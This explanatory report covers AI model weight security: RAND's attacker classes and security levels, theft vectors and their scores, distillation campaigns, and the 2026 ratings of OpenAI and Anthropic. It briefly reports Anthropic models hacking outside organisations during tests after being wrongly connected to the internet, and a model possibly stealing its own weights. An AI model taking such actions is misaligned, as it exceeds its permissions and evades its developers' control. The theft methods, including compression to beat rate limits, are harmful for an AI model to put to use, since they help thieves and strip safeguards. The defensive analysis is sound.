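# How Security Research on AI Model Weights Informs Dialogue Between Governments, Developers and Civil Society

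## Why model weights need protecting, and what each party knows

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model, so copying the weights is, for most purposes, copying the model. Security researchers study who might try to steal weights, how they might do it and how likely they are to succeed, and call the result a threat analysis. The subject involves more than the companies that train the models because nobody has all the relevant facts. Governments know most about the attackers, and developers know most about their own defences. Civil society and smaller firms know little about either, though a theft could harm them as much as anyone. A threat analysis that all of them accept gives them a common basis for discussion.

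### What a thief gets

A model's weights determine what output it produces from an input, such as a user's question, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Training sets the weights' values using an enormous number of examples. Language models train on trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which they process text.

Model weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most powerful models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only two other things, the model's architecture (its structure before training begins) and the computing power to run it. RAND put the computing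 cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. However, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's researchers as saying that weights would give cheap use of the full model in some cases, but not all.

RAND singled out weights from an AI company's other secrets for two reasons. Only the weights combine the results of the computing, data and algorithmic work, and they are easier to guard than most secrets. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) can fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and few uses require reading them in full. By contrast, an engineer can memorise a model's architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*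 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and the know-how behind better models, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and which someone can give away in a short conversation. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the developer Anthropic, estimated that protecting the weights took up almost half his job.

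Stealing the weights also lets a thief avoid the developer's safeguards. The filters that screen questions and answers, and the monitoring that catches abusive customers, run on the developer's computers, so a thief can run the model without them. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. That training is part of the weights and is copied with them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites research in which people with access to the weights disabled it by retraining the model on harmful examples. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy or send it a fix.

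Much of this applies equally to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. The two cases still differ in ways that matter. Closed models are on average more capable, although Bengio and colleagues put the lead at less than a year. A developer that plans to publish can also prepare for misuse. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or retrain the model for harm itself and see how bad the result is, as OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models. A developer that expects to keep the weights private has less reason to do either, and the thief takes the model as it stands. Then there is the question of who ends up with a copy. Publication arms everyone at once, including researchers and defenders, and leaves no point in guarding any particular copy. Theft arms one party, possibly in secret, and that party faces none of the legal,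 commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company. (Whether developers should publish weights at all is a separate dispute.)

### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. The two findings are consistent if leaks don't count as thefts, but that distinction matters little to someone harmed by a misused model.

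The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs AI models for other businesses. On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and in its first notice it reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders used a breach at a cloud provider to reach the company's development machines. Fireworks revised its account in November. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) covers the same notice but lists datasets and "other AI-related data" without mentioning weights. The reported access to weights was therefore partial and occurred at a hosting firm rather than a frontier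 developer, and neither article identifies the models involved.

No comparable loss at a frontier developer is publicly known. The Financial Times reported on weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026, but ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* pointed out that the story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

Distillation and unauthorised use can both look like weight theft. In distillation, a rival collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them, so it still has to do that training. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) had accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. As an example of unauthorised use, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported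 that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. They took no weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have done so if they had taken a copy of the model.

A nearly empty public record of weight theft is weak evidence that weights are safe, because several thefts could have happened without any being publicly confirmed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A government that held a rival's weights would benefit from keeping quiet, and a company that had lost its weights would have commercial reasons to do the same. Even with outside investigators, Fireworks took about a month to go from seeing no access to customers' models to confirming some.

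### Who knows what

Governments have intelligence on which foreign services are interested in AI companies and what those services can do. Bengio and colleagues list lack of access to classified threat intelligence among the reasons private companies may be unable to protect themselves alone. Governments do share some of what they know. The distillation warning was public, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI restricted staff access and kept internal systems offline by default, partly in response to US officials' warnings about industrial espionage.

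Governments cannot see inside the companies and may not even know which models exist to be stolen. In August 2026 Anthropic described a stronger model that it did not plan to release, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use only (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders learned of that model because the company chose to mention it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to document who possessed the weights of certain powerful models and how those weights were protected.

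Developers know where copies of the weights are stored, who can read them and which defences are still missing. They also see how criminals and spies use their platforms. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers hacking operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. This evidence concerns attackers who use Claude, but those who would try to steal Claude's weights may be different people who deliberately avoid opening an account.

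Even a developer's knowledge of its own systems is incomplete. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests as early as April 2026, after an error left them connected to the internet, and that the company found out only in July. Anthropic checked its 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them," said Gregory Allen, a former US defence official. An outside tip revealed the misuse by contractors. Neither episode involved stolen weights, but both are relevant to how far to trust a company's statement that it has seen no sign of theft.

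Security also varies a good deal between developers. Bengio and colleagues found that some have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Civil society groups and smaller firms rely mostly on what the other parties disclose or leak. Two people familiar with security assessments told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, good enough against conventional attacks but not against espionage by a capable state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify this. Some of the best public evidence on the security of two leading developers is therefore second-hand and anonymous. Smaller firms also depend on others for information about their suppliers' security. The workplace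 software company Notion learned through a notification that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers.

These outsiders still have a stake. Heather Frase, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VentureBeat that the people most likely to be harmed by openly available weights are those the model is used against, such as victims of identity theft involving faked video or audio, rather than those who download it. The same must be true of stolen weights.

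### RAND's "shared language"

RAND's attempt to bridge these gaps began with a 2023 interim report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They listed about 40 distinct ways to steal weights, which formed the core of the later work, and stressed that real attackers were already using these methods. In the final report, published in May 2024, RAND wrote of "the need for a shared language between AI developers and policymakers", grounded in the same technical definitions.

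RAND argues that companies are right to draw up their own security plans, because much of what goes into those plans is not safe to publish. But when a theft could endanger people outside the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the risk affects everyone, and policymakers need some way to engage with it. Several developers had by then published voluntary frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Such promises mean little to outsiders who cannot tell what the listed measures would achieve. If a company announces that it has halved the number of staff with access to its weights, that may well be progress, but a legislator cannot tell from the announcement whether a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could still get in. RAND wanted a vocabulary that connects security measures to the attackers they would stop.

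RAND (2024) said in its press release that the aim was "meaningful engagement between policymakers, AI developers, and other stakeholders", and presented its benchmarks as guidelines rather than requirements. It interviewed 32 experts, of whom fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the information security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND listed no category for civil society. The panel is sensible for a technical catalogue of attacks but less obviously suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept, which RAND did not claim to do.

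### What the parties have to settle

Governments, developers and civil society first need to agree roughly on how likely a theft is. The public record has too few cases to calculate a rate, so RAND relied instead on expert judgement about what each kind of attacker could do.

How much protection is enough depends on the model. RAND listed several considerations, including the danger a model poses to national security and whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere, but left the choice to others. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was too late to worry about leaked weights because open models were catching up anyway. If open models are about a year behind, good security delays access to a model's capabilities by about a year, and how much that helps depends on what the model can do and how defenders use the time. For some models, enough protection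 may not yet be possible. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

Protecting weights also raises the question of who pays. According to ynet, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work. A company that does this bears the whole cost and may lose ground to rivals that do not, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. RAND's later work on compliance lists competitive pressure among the reasons for the debate over a government role. Anthropic calls protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires co-operation between government and industry, which can also be read as an opening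 position in negotiations over who pays.

Outsiders also need a way to tell whether these protections work. ProtoThema reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to judge what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. Inspecting the security of weights is harder, because a full description of a company's defences would help a thief about as much as it would help an inspector.

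## Estimating who could steal the weights, and how

Security specialists use some everyday words more narrowly in a threat analysis. A threat is a party that could do harm, such as a criminal gang that sells stolen software. A vulnerability is a weakness that the gang could exploit, such as a server without the latest security updates. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a poorly guarded model that can do little damage may pose less risk than a well-guarded one that could help someone build a weapon.

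RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* covers threats, vulnerabilities and one component of risk, the chance that an attempted theft would succeed. RAND did not estimate how often anyone will try or how much harm a theft would do.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND first sorted attack operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each definition sets a rough upper limit on the people, time, money and skill behind an operation.

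| Class | People | Time | Budget | Skills and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional expertise, no existing tools or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broad competence in security, own hacking tools, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
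| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Hackers, spies and specialists in physical operations, with state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge, with access that a state has built up over decades |

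The classes are thresholds on a continuum. Four experienced hackers with $300,000 would exceed the limits of OC2 and so count as OC3.

The OC levels also describe operations rather than organisations. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. The leading states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but keep OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Whether China could steal a particular model therefore depends on how high a priority it gives the theft.

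OC3 covers both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The grouping makes the OC3 estimates harder to interpret, because each one reflects whichever attacker in the class is best at the method in question. A company worried only about gangs may be using an estimate that applies to its own staff instead.

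### Thirty-eight routes

An attack vector is one distinct route by which someone could steal the weights. RAND (2024) collected candidates from published work and from the experts it interviewed, then looked for a real attack of each kind. Most of the vectors on the final list have such a case behind them. RAND also accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for real cases that they could not document publicly. That produced 38 vectors in nine categories:

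- Running unauthorised code (four vectors), usually by exploiting a software flaw. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out.
- Compromising existing credentials (four), for example by tricking staff or finding passwords that someone left exposed.
- Undermining the access control system itself (four). The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG and weakened the devices it sold.
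- Bypassing the main security system (three), for instance by finding a forgotten copy. One employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop, which a thief took.
- AI-specific attacks (five), through flaws in machine-learning software or through the model's own answers.
- Non-trivial access to data or networks (three), such as wiretaps, or a USB stick that carries malicious code to a computer with no internet connection.
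- Unauthorised physical access (seven), from planting a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. A USB cable that costs $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.
- Supply chain attacks (three), through the companies that provide equipment, code or services.
- Human intelligence (five), which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

Few of RAND's real cases involve model weights. The cases show that the methods work against organisations that take security seriously, including intelligence agencies, and RAND infers that they would also work against an AI company. That inference is reasonable for gaining access but weaker for getting the weights out, since a file of several terabytes is much harder to remove unnoticed than a list of passwords.

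### Scoring the chances

RAND had to estimate the feasibility of 190 combinations of five attacker classes and 38 attack vectors. Experts scored feasibility from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative results, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some answered with ranges or in words, so the published scores show roughly where expert opinion centred and are not strict averages. RAND set aside views that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

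Each score stands for a band of probability. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. These eight rows give an idea of the range:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
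| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The machine-learning stack is the software and hardware that AI models run on. In January 2024, researchers revealed a flaw in it that let a malicious program read data, possibly including weights, from a graphics chip's memory. RAND used this row as the example in its press release, estimating that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. For most companies, the middle of the row probably matters more, since criminal gangs already score a 4.

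The figure in that last cell, more than 80 percent, is the chance that one operation by a top state, using one method, succeeds against an average technology company with only basic, widely available protection. The operation succeeds if it gets closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so the figure is not the chance that the state steals them. If the purpose of a method is to defeat a particular defence, RAND assumed that the target has that defence. A developer with stronger security should face lower odds, but RAND did not publish a second table for better-defended targets.

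For a developer with basic security, the most uncomfortable row is the one on tricking staff, where an amateur with a few days and $1,000 has roughly even odds of making progress. For attacks on less secure copies of the weights, the odds rise from about even for gangs to more than 80 percent for states. Military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5, although the strongest states can seize a building. Scores also reflect whether an attacker would accept a method's costs and dangers, which presumably explains the low figure.

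### A worked example

Suppose a legislator and a developer agree that a certain model should be safe from OC3, meaning organised criminals and insiders. They read down the OC3 column. Of the 38 vectors, 29 score above 1, and 13 score 4 or 5. Tricking staff and extending a foothold inside the network both score 5. The other eleven score 4:

- exploiting software that the company has not updated
- finding and exploiting new software flaws
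- using exposed passwords
- exploiting flaws in the machine-learning stack
- tampering with the machine-learning supply chain
- crafting a question that makes the model run malicious code
- planting a portable device
- compromising services or equipment that the company uses
- compromising outside code that the company builds into its own
- bribery
- extortion

If the developer announces that it has halved the number of staff with access to the weights, there are fewer people worth bribing, threatening or tricking, though a gang needs only one of them. The cut does very little about out-of-date software, the machine-learning stack or the company's suppliers, each of which also scores a 4. The legislator can then ask what would stop a gang that came in through a supplier's software, which is more useful than asking whether the cut was a good idea.

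The developer can use the same list to decide what to do next. If it halves access again, a gang can still choose a route that needs no employee, so the developer should probably spend next on checking outside code and isolating the machines that run the model. RAND notes more generally that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. The developer should also consider what defences cost, which the table leaves out, rather than simply work down from the highest score. A forgotten copy of the weights scores only 3 for OC3, but deleting it may cost almost nothing.

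The table also helps show where a company may need a government's help. Some vectors, such as getting a spy hired or evading physical access controls, score 1 for everyone below OC4 and higher for states. Few companies would think to guard against these if they had only criminals in mind. RAND counts such vectors inconsistently, giving eight in one part of its text and "about a dozen" in another, while the rows of the table show nine.

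Neither party can work out from the table how much a new defence lowers the odds. For that, they need to know which attackers each set of defences would stop. RAND's security levels are meant to show this.

### Limiting outgoing data

One defence does allow a simple calculation. Because the weights are so large, a limit on how fast data can leave the system forces a thief who works over the network to take longer:

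time to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

As an example with illustrative figures, suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes. Over an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is 125 million bytes per second, a thief could copy them in 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours. With a limit of 1 million bytes per second, it would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the thief had to hide among genuine traffic and could use only a tenth of the permitted rate, it would take about 231 days.

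How much a limit on data leaving the system would affect customers depends on what the model produces. At about four bytes of text per token, a limit of 1 million bytes per second would allow 250,000 tokens per second, which is enough for a lot of conversation but very little video. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and could be introduced without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and would do that use great harm.

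The limit gives the developer time to notice the theft, so its value depends on how quickly the developer detects intrusions. RAND says that most intrusions by state-level attackers go undiscovered for years, and a 23-day delay does little against such an intruder. The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights and every way out of the network, and it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed to steal the weights from months to days, so estimates that assume full-size weights need revising.

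### Losing a model without losing the weights

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of what makes them valuable, for example through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes distillation as a standard training technique, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

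NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. They believe that the Chinese government probably knew. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article relays a South China Morning Post report that the American developer Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data.

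RAND included distillation among its 38 vectors and scored it low, with no class of attacker above a 3. If the agencies are right, RAND underestimated what ordinary companies could do. But the comparison is not quite fair, because RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, and a distilled model has different weights from the original. The distilled model may also be worse. Tom's Hardware describes the Chinese models that people suspect of depending on distillation as not quite as capable as the American ones, but faster and far cheaper to develop.

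Model extraction, a related attack, tries to reconstruct the weights themselves. Each answer carries a little information about the weights that produced it, so in principle someone with enough answers could work out the weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models this way. Nobody knows how much of a frontier model's weights the method could recover, or whether part of the weights would be useful to a thief.

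A limit on outgoing data hardly affects distillation. A billion tokens of text is roughly 4 billion bytes, which could leave in a little over an hour under the limit that holds back the 2-terabyte model for 23 days. Storing the weights more securely does not help either, because the copier never touches them. According to Help Net Security, the agencies recommend stronger identity checks and monitoring for subscriptions that run around the clock without a human pattern of use. They also suggest that developers give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers and not know why. Some copiers avoid these checks by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, which Tom's Hardware reports makes the practice hard to stop entirely.

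Common terms prevent a pointless argument here, because a developer that reports no theft of weights and a government that reports a serious loss of capabilities to a foreign competitor may both be correct.

### How far to trust the scores

RAND's scores look more precise than the expert opinions they summarize. On model extraction, the experts' views ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, yet the published row of 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 looks like mild agreement that it is difficult. Experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about the two strongest classes, OC4 and OC5, about physical and human methods, and about whether attackers have large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. The scores are therefore least reliable for state attackers, the group governments worry about most.

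The same scale can also mean different things in different studies. In RAND's 2026 work on algorithmic know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the five classes and again published scores from 1 to 5. But their experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to that scale. A 3 in that study may therefore mean that the experts were divided, rather than that an attack has even odds.

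A score of 1 needs particular care because it covers chances of success up to 20 percent, even though RAND calls such attacks "likely infeasible" for the class in question. Suppose 20 amateurs try the same method independently. If each has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is about 88 percent. Both cases get a 1 in the table. RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall chance of success, but the scores alone don't show this.

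Combining different vectors creates a similar problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign typically uses several vectors, in sequence or in parallel. Suppose three independent vectors each have a 70 percent chance of success. If any one of them is enough to reach the weights, the attacker's chance is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. If the attacker needs all three in sequence, it is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. The scores are the same in both cases, and only someone who knows how the company's systems fit together can tell which calculation applies. In practice the vectors won't be independent either, since a company careless about one thing is often careless about others.

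RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, at least for the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The cost of an attack can also mislead. A flaw that gives control of a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. Most of RAND's analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to raid companies on its soil is in a much worse position. These are good reasons for caution about the OC4 and OC5 columns, but they apply less to amateurs and gangs, whose attacks become public more often.

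The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering, and password cracking. Change since then has gone beyond those seven. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI available in April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people with no special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, help from AI had made no statistically significant difference. The two lowest columns, OC1 and OC2, need to be scored again because RAND defined them as the work of one person with a given level of skill, and that person can now use AI to do work beyond that level.

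Defenders have the same tools. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 specialists, recommends that developers use AI to write more secure code and to audit systems on a large scale. These are proposals for future work, so they do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The paper also recommends studying what would happen if an advanced AI system attacked the infrastructure that hosts it. RAND defines its classes of attacker by people, months and dollars, so such a system has no obvious place in them.

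### Feasibility and intent

A high score means that an attacker could probably carry out an attack, not that anyone plans to. RAND assumed that attackers wanted to steal the weights, and considered only whether they would be willing to use a particular method if the theft required it. Two developers with the same defences would therefore get the same scores even if a foreign intelligence service was interested in only one of them.

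The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority in AI security, ahead of every technical measure. Deterrence works mainly on intent. A state that gives up a theft for fear of retaliation still has its hackers and the undisclosed software flaws it knows about, and it could change its mind later.

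Defences take much longer than that to build, which is an argument for planning around what attackers can do. But no company can afford to defend every model against OC5, and choosing which ones to defend that well requires some idea of what the strongest states want. Intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about that.

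## Security levels as a common scale

A security level describes which attackers a system would stop. RAND defined five, SL1 to SL5, to match its five operational capacity classes. A legislator who wants a model to be safe from organised criminals can ask for SL3 without knowing anything about encryption keys, and a developer can look up what security specialists think SL3 requires.

### The five levels

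| Level | A system that... | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, fairly regular software updates, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, monitoring of copies across the network, outside security reviews |
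| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) | Software through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them, a programme against malicious insiders, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even during use, practice attempts to steal them, four independent layers |
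| SL5 | could "plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the strongest states give top priority (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights that are not serving customers, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The wording in the table gets more cautious as the levels rise. An SL1 system will probably stop amateurs, while for an SL5 system one can only plausibly claim that it stops most, but not all, of the strongest operations.

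Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The levels are ranked, but the steps between them are not equal. The budget ceiling for an attack rises tenfold between OC1 and OC2 but a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, so being one level short can mean a small gap or a large one. SL2 also does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND first assigned measures to levels using its table of feasibility scores. A measure against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Getting a spy hired scores 1 until OC4, so measures aimed specifically at this start at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in repeated consultations with experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.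 Because a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 percent, the scoring rule can leave a level without a defence against an attack that would work one time in six.

Some of the measures did not exist in usable form when RAND published the scale. At SL4, RAND wanted confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a processor is working on it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but RAND judged it not ready for production use in mid-2024 and listed it with the qualifier "when available". More was missing at SL5. Banks and others keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request without ever releasing it. RAND recommended developing a similar device for models, one that would return a model's answers without releasing its weights. RAND avoided measures that needed new scientific research, but still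 concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community.

### An outcome and a checklist

Each level is a claim that certain attackers will probably fail. It comes with a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND estimates a company must install, at minimum, for a system at that level. People often use "SL3" for both the level and its benchmark, which causes a lot of confusion.

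A company can complete the list of measures and still not achieve the security that the level describes. For example, SL3 calls for two people to approve any sensitive use of the weights. If those two people approve each other's requests unread, an inspector can still record the measure as complete, but a thief needs to fool only one of them. Or the company might protect its main copy of the weights and forget about another one. RAND also assumes that capable attackers have methods nobody has publicly described, and no list can include a specific defence against those.

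RAND accepts that the best arrangement for a given organisation may differ from the benchmark, so a company might skip a measure and achieve the same thing in another way. A company that falls short on many items, however, probably hasn't found a substitute for all of them. The benchmark is therefore most useful for spotting such companies, and it is better evidence of weak security than of strong security.

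Partial scores are hard to interpret because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each level's list than about which ones contributed most to security. If a company has nine-tenths of the SL3 measures, nobody can say with much confidence whether the missing tenth is minor or is needed to stop a theft.

General security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels. The one published by NIST, the US standards agency, lets each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own money, but less so when a theft would hurt other people. It therefore chose a more prescriptive approach, while acknowledging that a security team may focus on RAND's list instead of its own particular weaknesses.

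### The ratings of December 2026

The scale made the news on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times published the anonymous rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah and the Free Press Journal article *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relayed the story, but neither names the assessors or describes how they worked. Both credit RAND with the scale but not with the assessments.

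Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 was itself well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Her assessment is a little harsher than the anonymous rating, under which one or both companies may have reached SL3. It is also better evidence in one respect, because readers know who made it.

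The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may not mean much. RAND's experts disagreed about the details of the SL3 benchmark, with some wanting it slightly higher and others slightly lower, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same company meets it.

A system at SL3 will probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but SL3 was never meant to stop a state. News coverage concentrated on hackers who work for states, though vulnerability to them follows from that definition. The more surprising claim is that the companies may fall short of SL3. A company just below that level may not be able to rely on stopping syndicates or insiders, yet ProtoThema took the rating to mean that the companies can withstand conventional attacks.

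Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema reported. Anthropic said countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment. OpenAI said model security was among its main priorities and that it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI's reply is hard to place on the scale because RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and "multiple" could describe any of these. Layers that share a weakness also should not count separately.

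Anthropic had conceded much of the criticism in August. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that the company's security was not enough against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The company said it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the level required. The admission about insiders fits Rosen's view, since SL3 covers insiders. The claim about other developers is weaker evidence because Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals, though the rating of OpenAI is consistent with it.

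Anthropic also listed model weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions, in a chapter on the danger that its own models might act against the company's intentions. In that case, the model itself could steal the weights. RAND's levels describe protection against people, so an SL3 rating would not show how well the company is protected against theft by a model.

By the end of November, Anthropic was devoting substantial resources to security. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps the company had taken voluntarily. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists the security steps. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in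 its internal systems. It was also moving more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted any of these steps.

The restricted clusters resemble the isolation that RAND introduces at SL4, and relying on in-house software resembles an SL5 measure. A company can have both and still fall below SL3, because each level also requires the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before starting the next, but it makes an exception for a company that must climb several levels within a few years, which should start early on whatever takes longest.

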